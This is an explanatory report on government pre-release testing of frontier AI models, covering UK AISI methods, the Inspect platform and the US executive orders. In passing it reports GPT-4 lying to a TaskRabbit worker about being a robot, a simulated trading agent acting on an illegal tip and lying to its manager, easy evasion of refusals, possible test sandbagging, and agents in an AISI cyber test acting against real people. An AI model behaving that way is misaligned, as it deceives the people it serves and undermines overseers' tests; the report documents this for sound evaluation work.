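# Government testing of AI models before release: the UK AI Security Institute and the US executive orders, 2023 to 2026

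## What a government test of an AI model is, and how such tests began

In a government test of an AI model, a state body examines what a new system can do and how well its developer has guarded it against misuse. Testing a system before its public release is called pre-deployment testing. Britain began such tests in the winter of 2023 to 2024, through an institute that works by agreement with developers. The United States has acted through two executive orders. The first, in 2023, imposed reporting duties on developers, and the second, in 2026, sets up voluntary early access.

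Both countries focus on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached at the time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft letters, write software and answer questions about chemistry. Which models count as frontier changes as new ones are released, and the UK government acknowledged in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that the term is contested. Developers train such a model on a very large body of text rather than programming each ability, so they then have to find out what it can do. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-4 System Card* that novel capabilities often emerge in more powerful models, and it spent months looking for them before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023.

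### Kinds of test

In a hypothetical case, a company has finished training a model that is unusually good with code, and its staff suspect that it could help someone break into a hospital's computer network. Testers can check this in several ways, which may give different results.

In a capability evaluation, testers try to find out what a model can do at its best, regardless of what the company intends to allow. They usually weaken or remove the safeguards, meaning the refusals, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harm. Otherwise, a model that refuses every question about hacking would score zero however skilled it was. The testers might give the model fifty programs with known flaws and count how many it exploits. Much of their work is elicitation, which means getting the model's best performance through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. The model might exploit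 ten of the programs with a bare prompt, but thirty-five with a command line and ten tries at each. A high score is therefore decent evidence of an ability, but a low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. The UK government listed this tendency to underestimate models' abilities among the research problems for its new institute.

A red-team exercise is a less scripted but still structured test in which people or programs act as adversaries to find a system's flaws. For example, a professional penetration tester might spend two days planning an attack on a fictitious hospital with the model's help, following whatever looks promising. She may find a danger that nobody thought to include in the fifty programs, but her notes will be hard to compare with someone else's on last year's model.

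In a safeguards test, the model's protections stay on, as they would for the public, and testers measure how hard they are to get around. The testers might pose as a hospital's security staff, or split a forbidden request into twenty harmless-looking pieces. They record how many hours it takes to get a usable answer and whether the company's monitoring detects them.

An uplift study measures how much better people do a task with the model than with existing tools such as web search. Researchers might recruit sixty computer-science students, give half of them the model and the other half only a search engine, and compare how far each group gets into a practice network. A model can know a lot about hacking but add little to what students find online. It can also help a beginner past a step where he would have given up, even if it can't finish an attack alone.

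The UK institute combines these methods because no single test gives a full view of a model's risks, as Ilott and Leung, then its director and chief technology officer, explain in *Our First Year*. Outside the institute, many people call all of these methods "red-teaming". In *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University warned that a legal requirement to "red-team" a model, without an agreed definition of the term, would leave companies to decide for themselves what they had to do.

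### Six questions for any testing regime

What a government learns from a test depends on both the kind of test and the terms on which the testers work. The answers to six questions show what those terms are.

1. Which models does the regime cover? A government can go by the computing power used in training, by measured ability, or by comparison with models already on the market.
2. Must developers take part, or may they decline?
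3. What access do the testers get? It can be the same chat window that customers use, a version without safeguards, or permission to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a particular task.
4. When does the testing happen? Testers may have weeks before a release, or days, or only the time after it, and the version they examine may differ from the one that goes on sale.
5. Who sees the results? The developer, ministers, allied governments and the public are all possible readers.
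6. What follows from a bad result? The range runs from a private letter to a ban on release.

Even an excellent evaluation of the hospital-hacking model would change little if testers started two days before launch, the report stayed secret and the company was free to ignore it.

### From war games to GPT-4

Red-teaming is much older than AI. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia's own troops and red ones for the enemy. Other accounts, including *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), trace the colour to the Cold War, when the presumed enemy was the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began to use red teams to look for weaknesses in classified computer systems. Computer security specialists took up the practice,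 and AI companies borrowed the word from them. Majumdar and colleagues think the practice lost something along the way, because a military red team challenged a plan's assumptions before anyone carried it out, whereas AI companies mostly probe a model they have already built.

GPT-4 is an early example of a frontier model that outsiders tested before release. Starting in August 2022, OpenAI recruited more than 50 experts, in fields from chemistry to nuclear risk, to test early versions. Outside cybersecurity specialists found that the model could explain some software flaws if the source code was short enough, but did poorly at building exploits for them. It was better at drafting phishing emails if the user already had background knowledge of the target.

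The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could acquire money and copy itself to new servers without human help. ARC's staff connected the model to a simple program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself. In one task, the model messaged a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to get a CAPTCHA solved. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. Overall, ARC found that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own.

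That finding was limited evidence, because ARC could not fine-tune the model and never had the version released to the public. OpenAI acknowledged that the released version was better at some of the things that had held the earlier ones back. It wrote that ARC would have to repeat the experiments on the final model, with ARC's own fine-tuning, before anyone could judge reliably. OpenAI had also chosen whom to invite to test the model.

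### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Ee and O’Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought them notable for aiming explicitly at frontier models. In the text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promise internal and external red-teaming for every major public release within scope. They undertake to pay particular attention to these risks:

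- help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons
- help with finding and exploiting software flaws
- the effects of giving a model tools, including control of physical systems
- a model's capacity to copy itself
- bias and discrimination

They also promise to publish reports on new models that include the safety evaluations, so far as it is responsible to disclose them.

The first version of the commitments covered only models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model already released, so a company that trailed the leaders could release its strongest model without the commitments applying to it. A second version that September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), set the threshold at each company's own most advanced model, which closed this gap for the companies that adopted it.

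The commitment also names no common series of tests or benchmarks, as lawyers at WilmerHale pointed out in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). It gives no government agency a right to test. The companies pick the independent experts and promise to engage with governments "as appropriate". The White House called the companies' commitments a first step towards binding obligations, and in October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which made developers report red-team results to the government.

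### The Taskforce and the Bletchley summit

The British government wanted to run its own tests. In a speech at London Tech Week in June 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access" to models for research and safety purposes. A week later, The Next Web observed in *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) that it was unclear what this meant in practice.

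The government gave the work to a new Foundation Model Taskforce, which had an initial £100 million and was modelled on the Covid Vaccine Taskforce. *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* announced that Hogarth, a technology investor, would be its chair. On 7 September it became the Frontier AI Taskforce. In its first progress report, published that day, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that a neutral third party had to develop the evaluations, since otherwise companies would be "marking their own homework". When Hogarth arrived in June, the whole Department for Science, Innovation and Technology employed one frontier AI researcher, who had three years of experience. Eleven weeks later the team's combined experience exceeded 50 years, and by the end of October Hogarth (2023) put it at 150. The growth was real, although combined years are an imperfect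 measure of expertise because hiring many beginners also raises the total.

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The testing agreement came out of a session on the second day. It is a chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which lists as participants ten countries, the European Union and ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China had signed the summit's general declaration but is not on this list.

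The participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models for national security, safety and societal risks. They acknowledged that new models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment, and that developers are responsible for devising and conducting safety tests. Governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring that external evaluations happen. They planned to invest in staff and tools for testing, and to share results with other countries where they could do so safely.

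The text goes little further than that. No company agreed to hand over a particular model, to do so by a particular date, or to provide it with its safeguards off. None promised to delay a release until testing was finished, to fix what the testers found, or to let them publish. The statement sets no penalty for not taking part. It also describes each government as dealing with the models "developed within their countries", which for most of the companies listed meant the United States. Britain's claim to test an American model rested on weaker passages about cooperation between governments with aligned interests, and about any government's duty to protect its citizens from models used on its territory.

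British officials described the result in stronger terms. In a press release, the UK government called it a move away from leaving the judgement of safety solely to the companies. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, wrote that nine leading companies had agreed to work with governments to test their next models before and after release (he presumably counted Google and Google DeepMind as one). His account describes the shared intentions fairly but overstates the obligations, because the participants at Bletchley agreed only in principle on when tests would take place and left access, publication and consequences to later bargaining.

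### The legal standing of AISI

In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, also published on 2 November, the government announced that the Taskforce would become permanent as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. AISI is a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose ministers answer to Parliament for it, as they did for the Taskforce. It had no statute of its own at first, and a year later Ilott and Leung still wrote of plans to give it one.

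AISI cannot approve or ban a model. In the founding paper, the UK government stated that AISI "is not a regulator", that its evaluations would not designate any system as safe, and that it would hold no responsibility for release decisions. Its evaluations have no pass mark. If AISI's staff found that the hospital-hacking model could carry out a full intrusion, they could tell the company, warn ministers and inform allied governments. They could not order the company to hold the model back, and they do not issue permits for harmless models. AISI's access to models was also unsettled at the start. Companies had promised access to the Taskforce, but the government wrote only that it would seek the same for AISI.

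Ministers justified setting up a tester without powers by arguing that they could not regulate a technology they did not understand, and that outsiders could not verify the results of companies' own tests. They added that only governments could test for some national security risks, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. Companies are presumably also more willing to give access to a body that cannot block a release, but without powers AISI depends on the goodwill of the firms it examines. On 5 February 2024 Hogarth reported that AISI had begun pre-deployment testing on models from leading AI companies, without naming the models or the companies.

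## October 2023: what the US executive order required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can bind private companies only where Congress has passed a law allowing it, so most of the order consists of instructions to officials on what to write, build or study. The duties on AI developers fill about a page in section 4.2, where Biden instructed the Secretary of Commerce to impose them within 90 days.

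### The two definitions

Section 3 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Dedicated teams usually do this testing using adversarial methods, often in a controlled environment and together with the developer. They look for flaws such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations, and risks from misuse.

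This definition is broad enough to cover both the penetration tester in the hospital example and an employee who spends an afternoon checking whether a chatbot gives men and women different advice about loans. It didn't require outside testers, a minimum level of effort or a version of the model without safeguards, so on its own it did little to address CSET's worry about vague red-teaming duties. It left the detail to guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had yet to write.

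The other definition covers the models that the government wanted to know about. A "dual-use foundation model" meets all of these conditions:

- Its developer trained it on broad data.
- It generally uses self-supervision, which means learning from raw data (for example by predicting the next word) without human labels.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
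- People can apply it across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

The order gives three examples of the last condition: making it much easier for non-experts to create or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyber attacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. It introduces them with "such as", so the list is not exhaustive.

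A model counts even if its developer sells it with safeguards that block the dangerous uses. The hospital-hacking model from the earlier example would qualify even if it refused every request about hospitals. This makes sense, since users can get around refusals and anyone who steals the model can remove them. But nobody knows whether a model meets the last condition until someone has tested it, so a developer that had run no tests could say in good faith that it knew of no dangerous ability. The order therefore places the duties on companies that develop "potential" dual-use foundation models, and uses computing power as a stand-in for danger until Commerce worked out a better measure.

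### Guidelines from NIST, tools from the Energy Department

Section 4.1 gave two agencies 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to complete their tasks. One was NIST, the part of the Commerce Department that writes standards but does not enforce them. It had to produce guidelines to enable developers, especially those building dual-use foundation models, to conduct red-team tests. The guidelines did not have to cover AI that forms part of a national security system. NIST also had to start work on benchmarks for evaluating and auditing dangerous capabilities, particularly in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and help make testing environments available.

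The Energy Department, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, had to plan and build tools to evaluate whether a model can produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats, or threats to critical infrastructure and energy security. The tools had to be able to assess "near-term extrapolations" of what AI could do, so that they would still be useful for the next generation of models. The department also had to develop guardrails against the same risks, and all of this work depended on available funds.

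The Energy Department's tools are the closest thing in these provisions to the "system for federal tests of major systems" that Texas Public Radio (2023) said the order set up, but section 4.1 does not require developers to submit models for testing with them. The Secretary of Energy was to consult private laboratories "as appropriate", and any access to an unreleased model would have depended on the company's agreement, as it did in Britain.

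### What developers had to report

Under section 4.2, companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models had to give the federal government information on three subjects, on an ongoing basis:

- **Training.** Companies had to report current and planned work to train, develop or produce such models, and how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers.
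- **Weights.** The weights are the parameter values, and anyone who has them can run a copy of the model. Companies had to report who owned and held them, and what physical and digital security protected them.
- **Red-team results.** Companies had to report how a finished model had performed in relevant red-team tests based on NIST's guidance, and what they had done to meet safety objectives, such as mitigations that improved the results.

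Until NIST issued its guidance, the order also required companies to report the results of any red-team testing they had conducted on four topics: lowering the barrier to biological weapons for non-state actors, discovering software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

The topics closely follow the voluntary commitments of July but leave out chemical and radiological weapons, bias, and discrimination. A company that tested whether its model helped with nerve agents therefore had no clear duty to report the result during the interim period, even though the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model mentions chemical weapons.

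### A duty to report, without a duty to test

Section 4.2 did not require companies to test their models. The interim rule covered "the results of any red-team testing that the company has conducted", so a company that had done no red-team testing had no results to report. It still had to report its training plans and security measures.

The wording is less clear for the period after NIST's guidance. Companies were then to report a model's "performance in relevant AI red-team testing based on guidance developed by NIST", which could be read as assuming that every such model would be tested this way. Commerce might have tried to write a rule on that reading. But the duty was still to "provide" information, and the guidelines were meant to enable tests. Section 4.4 also suggests that section 4.2 did not require testing. In it, Biden asked the Secretary of Homeland Security to recommend ways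 of regulating models that might help with weapons of mass destruction, "including requirements for safety evaluations". He would hardly have needed that advice if section 4.2 had already imposed such requirements.

A duty to report test results can discourage thorough testing, because a company that tests more thoroughly has more bad results to disclose. The voluntary commitments reduced this problem for the 15 companies that had made them by October, since those companies had also promised to test. Other developers had only the duty to report.

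The order also gave the government no power to delay a release. Section 4.2 did not require approval or a waiting period, and it did not authorize officials to order a fix or withdraw a model. It also set no reporting deadline tied to a model's launch. Companies had to report planned training, so officials would probably have learned of a large model early, but companies could lawfully have reported their red-team results after releasing it to the public.

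The White House described the order in much stronger terms. Its fact sheet, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), stated that companies must share the results of "all red-team safety tests" and that the measures would ensure systems were safe before companies made them public. Biden went further at the signing, saying that the order would make companies "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe "before allowing them to be used" and share "rigorous independent test results" (White House, *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*, 2023). Section 4.2 does not require proof of safety or an independent tester.

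Reporters had these statements on the day, and several of their accounts overstate the order in the same way. Axios' *Biden's "aggressive" AI order will make firms share some test data* (2023) and BusinessLIVE (2023) both reported that companies had to share their results before release, but section 4.2 sets no such deadline. In *Biden executive order imposes new rules for AI. Here's what they are*, Zahn (2023) incorrectly reported for ABC News both that companies must conduct safety tests and that the government could force a company to improve or abandon a product after worrying results. In the same article, the political scientist Sarah Kreps complained, more accurately, that the order lacked an enforcement mechanism.

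Other writers were more accurate. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) described a requirement to disclose details of training and safety tests. Klare (2023), in *Biden Issues Executive Order on AI Safety*, pointed out that the government could not stop a deeply flawed model from being sold. He thought the reports might still have an effect, because large customers such as the Defense Department might refuse to buy a model that had done badly in tests. That is plausible for federal buyers but less so for private ones, since section 4.2 requires companies to report the results to the government and doesn't provide for publishing them.

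As late as May 2026, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) repeated the misreading, stating that Biden had used the Defense Production Act "to require AI model testing".

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the government could make private industry produce what the military needed. Three of its titles survive. Title I lets the president allocate materials and put government orders ahead of a company's other contracts. Title III provides loans, subsidies and purchases to expand production. Title VII contains various other provisions, including section 705, which lets the president demand information from companies.

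Biden's order cites the Act without naming a provision. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* identified section 705 as the main provision, based on the order's wording and later statements from Commerce. That probably explains why section 4.2 requires only reporting, since section 705 lets the government require reports and inspect records but does not mention approving products. The Institute thought a president could in theory use Title I to build a partial licensing system, for example by allocating AI chips only to companies that met certain conditions. It considered this unlikely, and Biden did not try it.

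The order would also require cloud companies to report foreign customers who rent computers to train large models that could be used for cyber attacks. This requirement rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, as Biden explained to the Speaker of the House in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), so the dispute over the Defense Production Act doesn't affect it.

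Critics first argued that the order did not fit the purpose of the Act. In a letter led by the Utah Attorney General, twenty Republican-led states told the Secretary of Commerce that the law permits a president to order the production of military materials but not to supervise the development of a technology. In passages that Fox News published, they called the reporting requirements "merely a pretext" for finding out who was building AI models and putting pressure on them. The Institute found the public arguments of this kind legally dubious. Section 705 expressly grants a power to collect information, and the government can use it without ordering any production. The states also objected to "mandatory testing", which the order did not impose.

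Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, made a more careful case. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president demand information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the Act, or to study whether US industry can support national defence. In her view, this discretion extends only to the Act's purpose of ensuring that critical goods are available for defence. AI was not in short supply, and Biden had justified his order partly as a response to discrimination, job losses and fraud, which have little to do with defence. She added that a court might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to read general wording as granting powers of great economic or political significance.

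Her argument is weakest on the aims of the reporting duties. She takes them from the order's opening policy statements, which range from watermarks to competition. Section 4.2 itself refers to national defence and the protection of critical infrastructure, and the Act's definition of national defence has included critical infrastructure since Congress widened it after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Biological weapons and software exploits fit that definition fairly easily. On economic significance, Mehra acknowledged that she had no figures for the cost. One cost she feared was delayed products, but the order did not require anyone to delay a release.

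She also accepted that a president could go quite far with a better justification. She thought courts would probably defer to an order making AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. She also suggested that the government could lawfully use the Act to require developers to evaluate their models and train them to counter hostile uses such as cyber attacks. Biden's order did not impose such a duty to test. So she objects largely to how loosely Biden tied the order's duties to defence.

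## 2024: how the UK institute tests a model

AISI was testing models before American agencies had written the guidance that Biden's order called for. It had about two dozen researchers when it set out its plan in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* on 9 February 2024. In October it published *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a longer account based on several tests of unreleased models.

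### The four areas

AISI divides its work into misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. It had already run small experiments in these areas around the time of the Bletchley summit, some with outside partners, and they illustrate what each area covers. AISI intended its summit demonstrations to show a broad audience the state of the field, and cautioned that they were not robust evaluations.

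AISI's work on misuse examines whether a model makes it easier for people to cause harm. It concentrates on chemistry, biology and cyber attacks, where the harm could be largest. With the security firm Trail of Bits, it broke a cyber attack into tasks and had specialists compare language models with experts on each one. They concluded that models might help a novice with a limited number of them. However, the study had no group of novices working without a model, so it couldn't measure uplift. In other experiments, models and web search often gave users about the same level of information. Models could sometimes also coach a user through a problem, which a search engine can't do, but they were wrong often enough that they might leave a beginner worse off.

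Societal impacts include the effects of ordinary use. In one experiment, AISI described a teenager who liked French and history to a language model and asked for career advice. The model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when the teenager had affluent parents, but 13% of the time when the parents were less affluent, in which case it usually suggested becoming a historian. By October 2024 the societal impacts team was also studying criminal misuse and social destabilisation.

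The work on autonomous systems covers agents, which are models that take many steps towards a goal by themselves, using tools such as a browser or a command line. METR, the research group that had tested GPT-4 as part of ARC, gave an agent only the instruction to steal a volunteer student's login details. The agent made a plan, and in one run it researched the student accurately and drafted a convincing email, but it failed to set up an account to send the email from. Apollo Research, another AI safety group, put a model in charge of a fictional company's investments and had a simulated colleague pass it an illegal stock tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time and often lied about it to its manager afterwards. This was a single simulated scenario, so the 70% isn't an estimate of how often agents would behave this way in real companies.

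To test safeguards, AISI and the company Faculty AI tried to get around models' refusals. Basic prompting worked immediately. More sophisticated techniques took a couple of hours, and AISI thought people with fairly little skill could use them.

### Which models, and how much testing

AISI could not test every new model. It said in its February statement that it would choose models by their estimated risk, based on the computing power used to train them and how widely available they would be. During its first year, it tested models that it expected to match or beat the best existing ones. Training compute is a reasonable guide because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, but AISI acknowledged that this approach could miss other dangerous systems. A small model trained on specialised biological data might be one.

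AISI also wanted to test models again after release, because earlier results may no longer hold. A developer may add web search or let customers fine-tune the model, and outsiders may find a new way to improve its performance.

The techniques differ a lot in cost. Automated tests can cover many subjects in days, while an uplift study with human volunteers takes much longer and covers only a few tasks. AISI therefore piloted three tiers, in which worrying results from cheap tests lead to more expensive ones:

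| Tier | What testers do | When they do it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated question sets and tasks | First, across many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting |
| Standard | Elicitation tailored to the model, new attacks on safeguards, some expert red-teaming | When light tests suggest a relevant advance over earlier models | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes an uplift study | After a large jump in ability or a worrying result in standard tests | Several weeks |

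In the expert red-teaming, some specialists work through a fixed scenario, such as the steps of a particular crime. Others start from a broad goal such as "make a lot of money" and see how far the model gets. They usually try each scenario only once.

The tiers save time, but they depend on the light tests catching every dangerous model. If a light test misses an ability, nobody starts the more careful work that would have found it. AISI described the scheme as a work in progress and said it was an open scientific question how well results from one tier predict results from the next.

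### One evaluation from start to finish

AISI's broadest and fastest tests are sets of open-ended questions. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by AISI researchers Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, explains how their team builds them. Suppose AISI wants to know whether a new model could help a beginner do laboratory work with a dangerous microbe.

The testers start with a threat model, which AISI calls a risk model. It describes how one of the AI model's abilities could lead to real harm, covering who the beginner is, where he would get stuck, and what help would get him further. AISI had few finished risk models at first, so it developed them alongside the questions and used early results to decide which dangers to study in more detail.

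Next, specialists help write questions that such a beginner might ask, including questions based on misconceptions. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found that question writers often end up writing exam questions, which can be hard without being relevant to the risk. The writers avoid anything that a simple web search would answer, since a model may have memorised it. They can't have the model help with an actual weapon, so they use harmless tasks that need similar skills, and experts check that the skills are similar. For each question, they write guidance on what counts as a correct, partially correct or incorrect answer. People or AI systems then try the questions, and the team revises both the questions and the guidance, usually two or three times.

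AISI tries to finish all of this before it gets access to the model, because there may be little time left before release. The testers can settle the exact prompts only once they can try the model. AISI also drafts the report in advance, including the kinds of headline claim it expects to make. This is a form of preregistration, in which researchers commit to a method before seeing any data, which makes it harder to pick whichever analysis gives the most striking result.

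The terms of access decide how much they can learn from it. AISI wants these things from a developer:

- a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, as well as the version meant for the public
- the ability to switch the other safeguards on and off
- permission to fine-tune the model
- regular conversations with the staff who know the model best, and the results of the company's own tests
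- protection for the test itself, such as a guarantee that the company will not log the questions

The last item matters because a company that kept the questions could train its next model on them, even by accident. AISI considers all of these items necessary for a good evaluation, but no developer has to agree to them.

Once they have access, the testers work on elicitation. They divide the questions into three sets. They take worked examples for the prompt from the first set, use the second to compare prompts and settings, and save the third for the final test. Without this separation the score would mean little, because a model can score 100% if the correct answers are in the prompt. They tune the prompt and settings separately for each model, because some models improve a lot with worked examples while others are more sensitive to temperature, the setting that controls how random the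 answers are.

The team does this once, with every technique that seems likely to help, although in principle it would repeat the process for each kind of user, with only the tools that user would have. The result is therefore an estimate of what a highly skilled user could get from the model. It probably overstates what the beginner in the example would get, although he may have the same tools in a year if companies build them into their products.

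The score also needs a human baseline, meaning the results of people who answer the same questions. Experts with plenty of time and web access show roughly the best that humans can do. Novices with little time are closer to an ordinary user without the model. Because the choice of baseline changes what a high score means, AISI asks the officials who will read the results which comparison would worry them.

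Human participants were paid a basic fee for each answer plus a bonus for each correct one. Some who found a question too hard typed a short wrong answer and moved on to the next question to earn another fee. This makes the humans look less capable than they are, and the model look better by comparison. Before using a payment scheme in a large experiment, AISI now asks colleagues to find ways to cheat it.

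The model's answers are 100 to 400 words long, and experts would take too long to mark them all, so a second language model marks most of them using the written guidance. It records refusals separately from wrong answers so that testers don't mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. Human experts typically mark 50 answers from each question set as a check when the tested model is much more capable than earlier ones or comes from an unfamiliar family.

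AISI uses Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the marks agree. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen report typical values of 0.75 to 0.90 for finished question sets. They also check whether the automatic marker favours some models over other models or over humans, because this bias distorts comparisons more than consistent harshness does.

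Even with a good marker, results are uncertain because a model may answer the same question well once and badly the next time. The testers therefore usually collect five answers and average the marks. The average estimates how good an answer a user will get by asking once. Someone who asks five times and can recognise the best answer will do better, but a beginner may not be able to tell which answer is best. For tests with human participants, testers can calculate in advance how many people they need to detect a difference of a given size. AISI has kept working on these problems, and its *Science of Evaluations* page lists two statistical methods from 2025, including one for checking automatic markers.

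After testing a model, AISI reports to the developer, which can use the findings to fix weak safeguards. AISI does not guarantee that its findings are accurate, and it publishes only some of them, leaving out proprietary and security-sensitive material. It also keeps details of its methods confidential so that nobody can prepare a model for the test. In October 2024 it was still working out how to tell a company about findings that involve national security. It had also only begun to define thresholds, which are results it would agree in advance to treat as a sign of severe risk, so officials still had to judge case by case how worrying a score was.

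### Why a dangerous model can look safe

A dangerous model can look safe if it is tested too few times. Suppose the hospital-hacking model has a 10% chance of getting into the network on any one attempt. A tester who runs it once will probably see it fail. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who runs it ten times has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting in at least once. The tester's result is accurate for a single attempt, but a minister who used it to judge the danger would be badly misled.

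Missing tools have a similar effect. A model may make a typing error that it would have corrected if the testers had shown it the error message. Testers supply tools and feedback through a scaffold, software that lets the model run commands, see the results and try again. They can also ask the model to break a problem into parts, have several copies criticise each other's work, or generate many answers and keep the best.

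AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, cites research in which these techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute would have. Testers who skip them may therefore get results like those of a much smaller model.

AISI's protocol is meant to make elicitation less dependent on individual skill. Researchers run a pilot study, compare each technique with a proper baseline, and look for gross failures such as a tool that the model can't use. They also share techniques that didn't work so that colleagues don't repeat them. A year later, NAAIMES (2026), an international network on AI measurement and evaluation, published advice for outside evaluators that included guidance on elicitation.

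Another check is to compare a scaffold with other teams' scaffolds. In spring 2024 AISI tested its own on GAIA, a public set of tasks for AI assistants, and scored 25%. The leading scaffold scored 32%, and the next-best after AISI's scored 24%. AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) correctly describes this as a top-three place, but the gap to the leader also suggests that a better scaffold might have improved the performance of the models AISI was testing.

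Testers may still miss some of what a model can do. In October 2024 AISI wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to be close to the most a motivated actor could achieve. It also said that someone might manipulate a future model to fail particular tests, in which case a low score would be weak evidence of its abilities.

### Inspect, the software that runs the tests

AISI wrote testing software called Inspect and released it under an open-source licence on 10 May 2024. In *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), the UK government described Inspect as the first AI safety testing platform that a state-backed body had released for wider use. Anyone can download it and use it to test models from any of the large developers.

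An Inspect test of an agent has four parts. A very small example in *Sandboxing*, a page of the software's documentation, uses all of them to check whether a model can look for a file on a computer:

- The dataset holds the questions and the correct answers. This one has a single question, whether there is a file named "bar.txt" in the current directory, and the answer is "Yes".
- The solver is the procedure for getting an answer out of the model. Here it gives the model a tool for listing files and then sends it the question.
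- The sandbox is an isolated environment in which the model's tools can do their work. Inspect creates one for this question and puts a file called "bar.txt" in it.
- The scorer marks the result. Here it checks whether the model's answer includes the word "Yes".

When the test runs, the model reads the question and calls the tool. Inspect lists the files in the sandbox and returns the list to the model. The list includes "bar.txt", so the model answers yes.

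The example also shows how a simple test can go wrong, since a model that guessed "yes" without looking would get full marks. Capture-the-flag challenges avoid this problem by requiring the model to find a hidden string of text, the "flag", which it can only reach by first doing something difficult, such as breaking a weak cipher. The model can hardly guess the string, and a scorer can check it automatically. Because the parts are interchangeable, a tester can give the same challenge to ten models, or replace a plain prompt with a complicated agent, without changing anything else. In a capture-the-flag example in the *Inspect* documentation, the agent gets a command line, three attempts to submit the flag and a limit of 30 messages.

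Isolation becomes more important as models become more capable, because an agent under test may run any command. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends the model's commands into it. Testers decide which tools the model gets, how strongly to protect the machine that hosts the sandbox, and whether the model can reach the internet. The basic sandbox has no network connection by default, but testers who write their own configuration have to switch the connection off themselves and can easily leave it on by mistake. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations.

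Other testers have adopted Inspect. Apollo Research gave up its own system after trying Inspect for three months, and METR built its testing platform on top of it. AISI says a companion collection contained more than 200 ready-made tests by mid-2026. Outsiders can check how AISI's tools work and repeat tests that use public questions, but the most sensitive question sets remain private.

### The first published results

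AISI published its first technical results in May 2024, from tests it had run in April on models already available to the public. It identified the models only by colours and gave no version numbers, so the results could not embarrass a developer or help a customer choose a product. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that readers could not tell whether the models were the latest versions.

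AISI tested five models: Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Its October 2024 paper gives the number as four, which is wrong for the exercise as a whole. The mistake may come from the safeguards tests, for which AISI published results on every model except Yellow. The agent results cover only Purple, Green and Blue.

The figures are a useful first baseline, but later models have done much better. For example, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks as just over 10% in early 2024 and 50% by the time of the report.

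#### Chemistry and biology

The models answered more than 600 private questions on basic and advanced biology, advanced chemistry and the automation of biology, including how to use laboratory robots. AISI compared their answers with those of experts who had PhDs or relevant work experience. The experts could search the web and had up to an hour for each question.

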